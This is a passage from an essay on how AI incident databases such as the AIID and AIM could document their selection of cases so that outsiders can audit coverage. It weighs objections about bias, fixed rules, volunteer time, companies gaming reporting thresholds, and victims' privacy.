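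An auditor must be able to **rerun the search**, because rereading the queue cannot reveal events that never entered it. AIM's search by tags, for example, could miss a story about a welfare agency's "automated system". With the full list of tags and access to the news platform, an auditor could search for untagged stories and see how many qualify. The AIID has no central search to repeat, so an auditor could choose one country and one month, search the local press and court records thoroughly, and compare the results with the database.

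An auditor can estimate a database's coverage by taking a list of qualifying cases from another source and counting how many the database holds. If it holds 14 of 40 court rulings on AI harm, its coverage of such cases is about 35%, with a margin of error from roughly 22% to 50%. The estimate will be too high if the list comes from the same news that fills the database. This audit requires only the published criteria and a searchable database, so outsiders can do it without the editors' help.

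*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. At least ten other systems supplement the regulator's main source of these reports. No AI incident database seems to have a comparable figure.

The auditor removes one source at a time and recalculates the main result, much as the Agent Incident Registry's team did. The same exercise can expose hidden links between databases. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Anyone who uses the two databases' overlap to estimate how many incidents both missed should first remove those 25. Nobody could make the same correction for any incidents the AIID submitted to AIAAIC, because AIAAIC did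 not name its contributors.

### The argument for documentation

The case for keeping such records has four premises:

1. Conclusions drawn from a collection depend on how its compilers selected the cases.
2. Outsiders cannot check a selection that the compilers keep hidden.
3. Documentation lets them check it.
4. The gain from this exceeds the cost.

If all four are true, compilers should document their selection whenever other people use the collection as evidence.

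The first premise holds for claims about rates, shares, rankings and trends. It does not hold for the claim that a kind of failure can happen, because one verified record is enough to establish that. A database that supplies a yearly chart therefore needs a log of rejected candidates, while a teacher's list of instructive failures hardly needs one.

The second premise is also a little too strong. Abraham and colleagues tested the AIID against California's collision reports without seeing any editorial records. Such a comparison shows that cases are missing, but only the editors' records can show why. The reason matters because the AIID needs more contributors or automatic searches if contributors never sent in the collisions, and different rules if editors rejected them.

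#### A documented bias is still a bias

The main objection to the third premise is that disclosing that a database favours English-language news does not correct the bias. Disclosure might even do harm, if readers assume that compilers who know about a problem have dealt with it.

The objection holds for general warnings, which most databases already give. Detailed records are more useful because readers can act on them. If every entry lists the language of its sources, a researcher can exclude languages that the database covers badly, or compare trends within one language. Some biases cannot be corrected, because no log includes harms that nobody noticed. Readers can then at least tell from the records which questions the collection cannot answer.

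#### Fixed rules miss new kinds of harm

Documentation might also make editors reluctant to change their rules, and a database still using rules from 2020 would handle the AI agents of 2026 badly. The AI Incident Database uses adaptive criteria because there is no agreed line between AI and other software. But the practitioners in Mengesha and colleagues' survey want consistency over time, which seems to require fixed criteria.

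Versioned rules can largely satisfy both demands. Editors can change a rule if they date the change and mark the records that qualify only because of it. If a database grows from 100 incidents one year to 150 the next, but 30 of the 150 qualify only under a new rule, the rise under the old rule is 20%, not 50%.

#### Volunteers lack time

Compilers do the work of keeping records and pay for it, but other people get most of the benefit. McGregor describes years of work on a tight budget and a jump in hosting costs in December 2025. The month before, users had downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. Keeping records also leaves compilers less time to find incidents.

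But the most useful record takes little time to keep. A one-minute note on each of the AIID's 5,866 submissions up to the spring of 2026 would have taken about 98 hours, or roughly 18 hours a year. AIM would need even less work, because its software already labels every event and would only have to save the labels. A year of labels, covering about 365,000 events, would fit easily on a phone. The licence for the news articles may prevent the OECD from republishing their text, but a link, a label and a reason would be enough for most purposes.

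Making the selection fully repeatable takes far more work, which is probably not worthwhile for a volunteer project. Reconstructing the reasons for decisions made years ago isn't worthwhile either. The audits also take time, but the editors don't have to do them. McGregor says that central banks, intergovernmental organisations and corporations rely on the AIID. These organisations could afford to pay an auditor for five hours, or even 48.

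#### Companies can game published thresholds

If a company knows exactly which events count, it can try to stay just outside the definition. Wei and Heim describe this happening with data breaches. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

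Vague rules do not prevent this behaviour. Wei and Heim also describe carmakers that faced unclear requirements to hand over documents about safety defects. The carmakers denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and gave regulators misleading answers. One later issued a recall for the problems it had denied. With a clear rule, outsiders can at least find the loophole and press for its removal, as happened with the encrypted data.

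Gaming is a bigger danger for official registers than for databases built from the news, because a company decides what it reports to a regulator but has much less control over what journalists write. Safety tests can also be gamed if developers see the prompts, which is a good reason to publish the rule for choosing the prompts but not the prompts themselves.

#### Victims and sources need privacy

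A public log of rejected candidates could hurt people. Editors may have rejected a submission because it accused someone without evidence, and the log would spread the accusation. Victims can also be recognisable without their names, for instance if a record gives a child's age and the name of a small town. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to describe most victims by group, such as "elderly scam victims", and to name individuals only when they are central to the event or have chosen to speak publicly.

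This is the most serious objection, and it rules out complete openness. A database could instead publish a short entry for each rejected candidate, with the date, the type of source and the reason, and show the full material only to auditors who promise confidentiality. The auditors would publish their sample size and the number of errors, but not the cases.

American aviation's voluntary reporting system has long handled sensitive reports in a similar way. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports. But its success has been hard to copy. Only 23 of about 800 companies had joined NASA's similar programme for the railways by 2022.

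A confidential auditor of a public database would have an easier task, because only the editors would have to consent. Readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, but two auditors could work separately on the same sample and publish how often they agreed, giving readers some evidence of how far that trust is justified.
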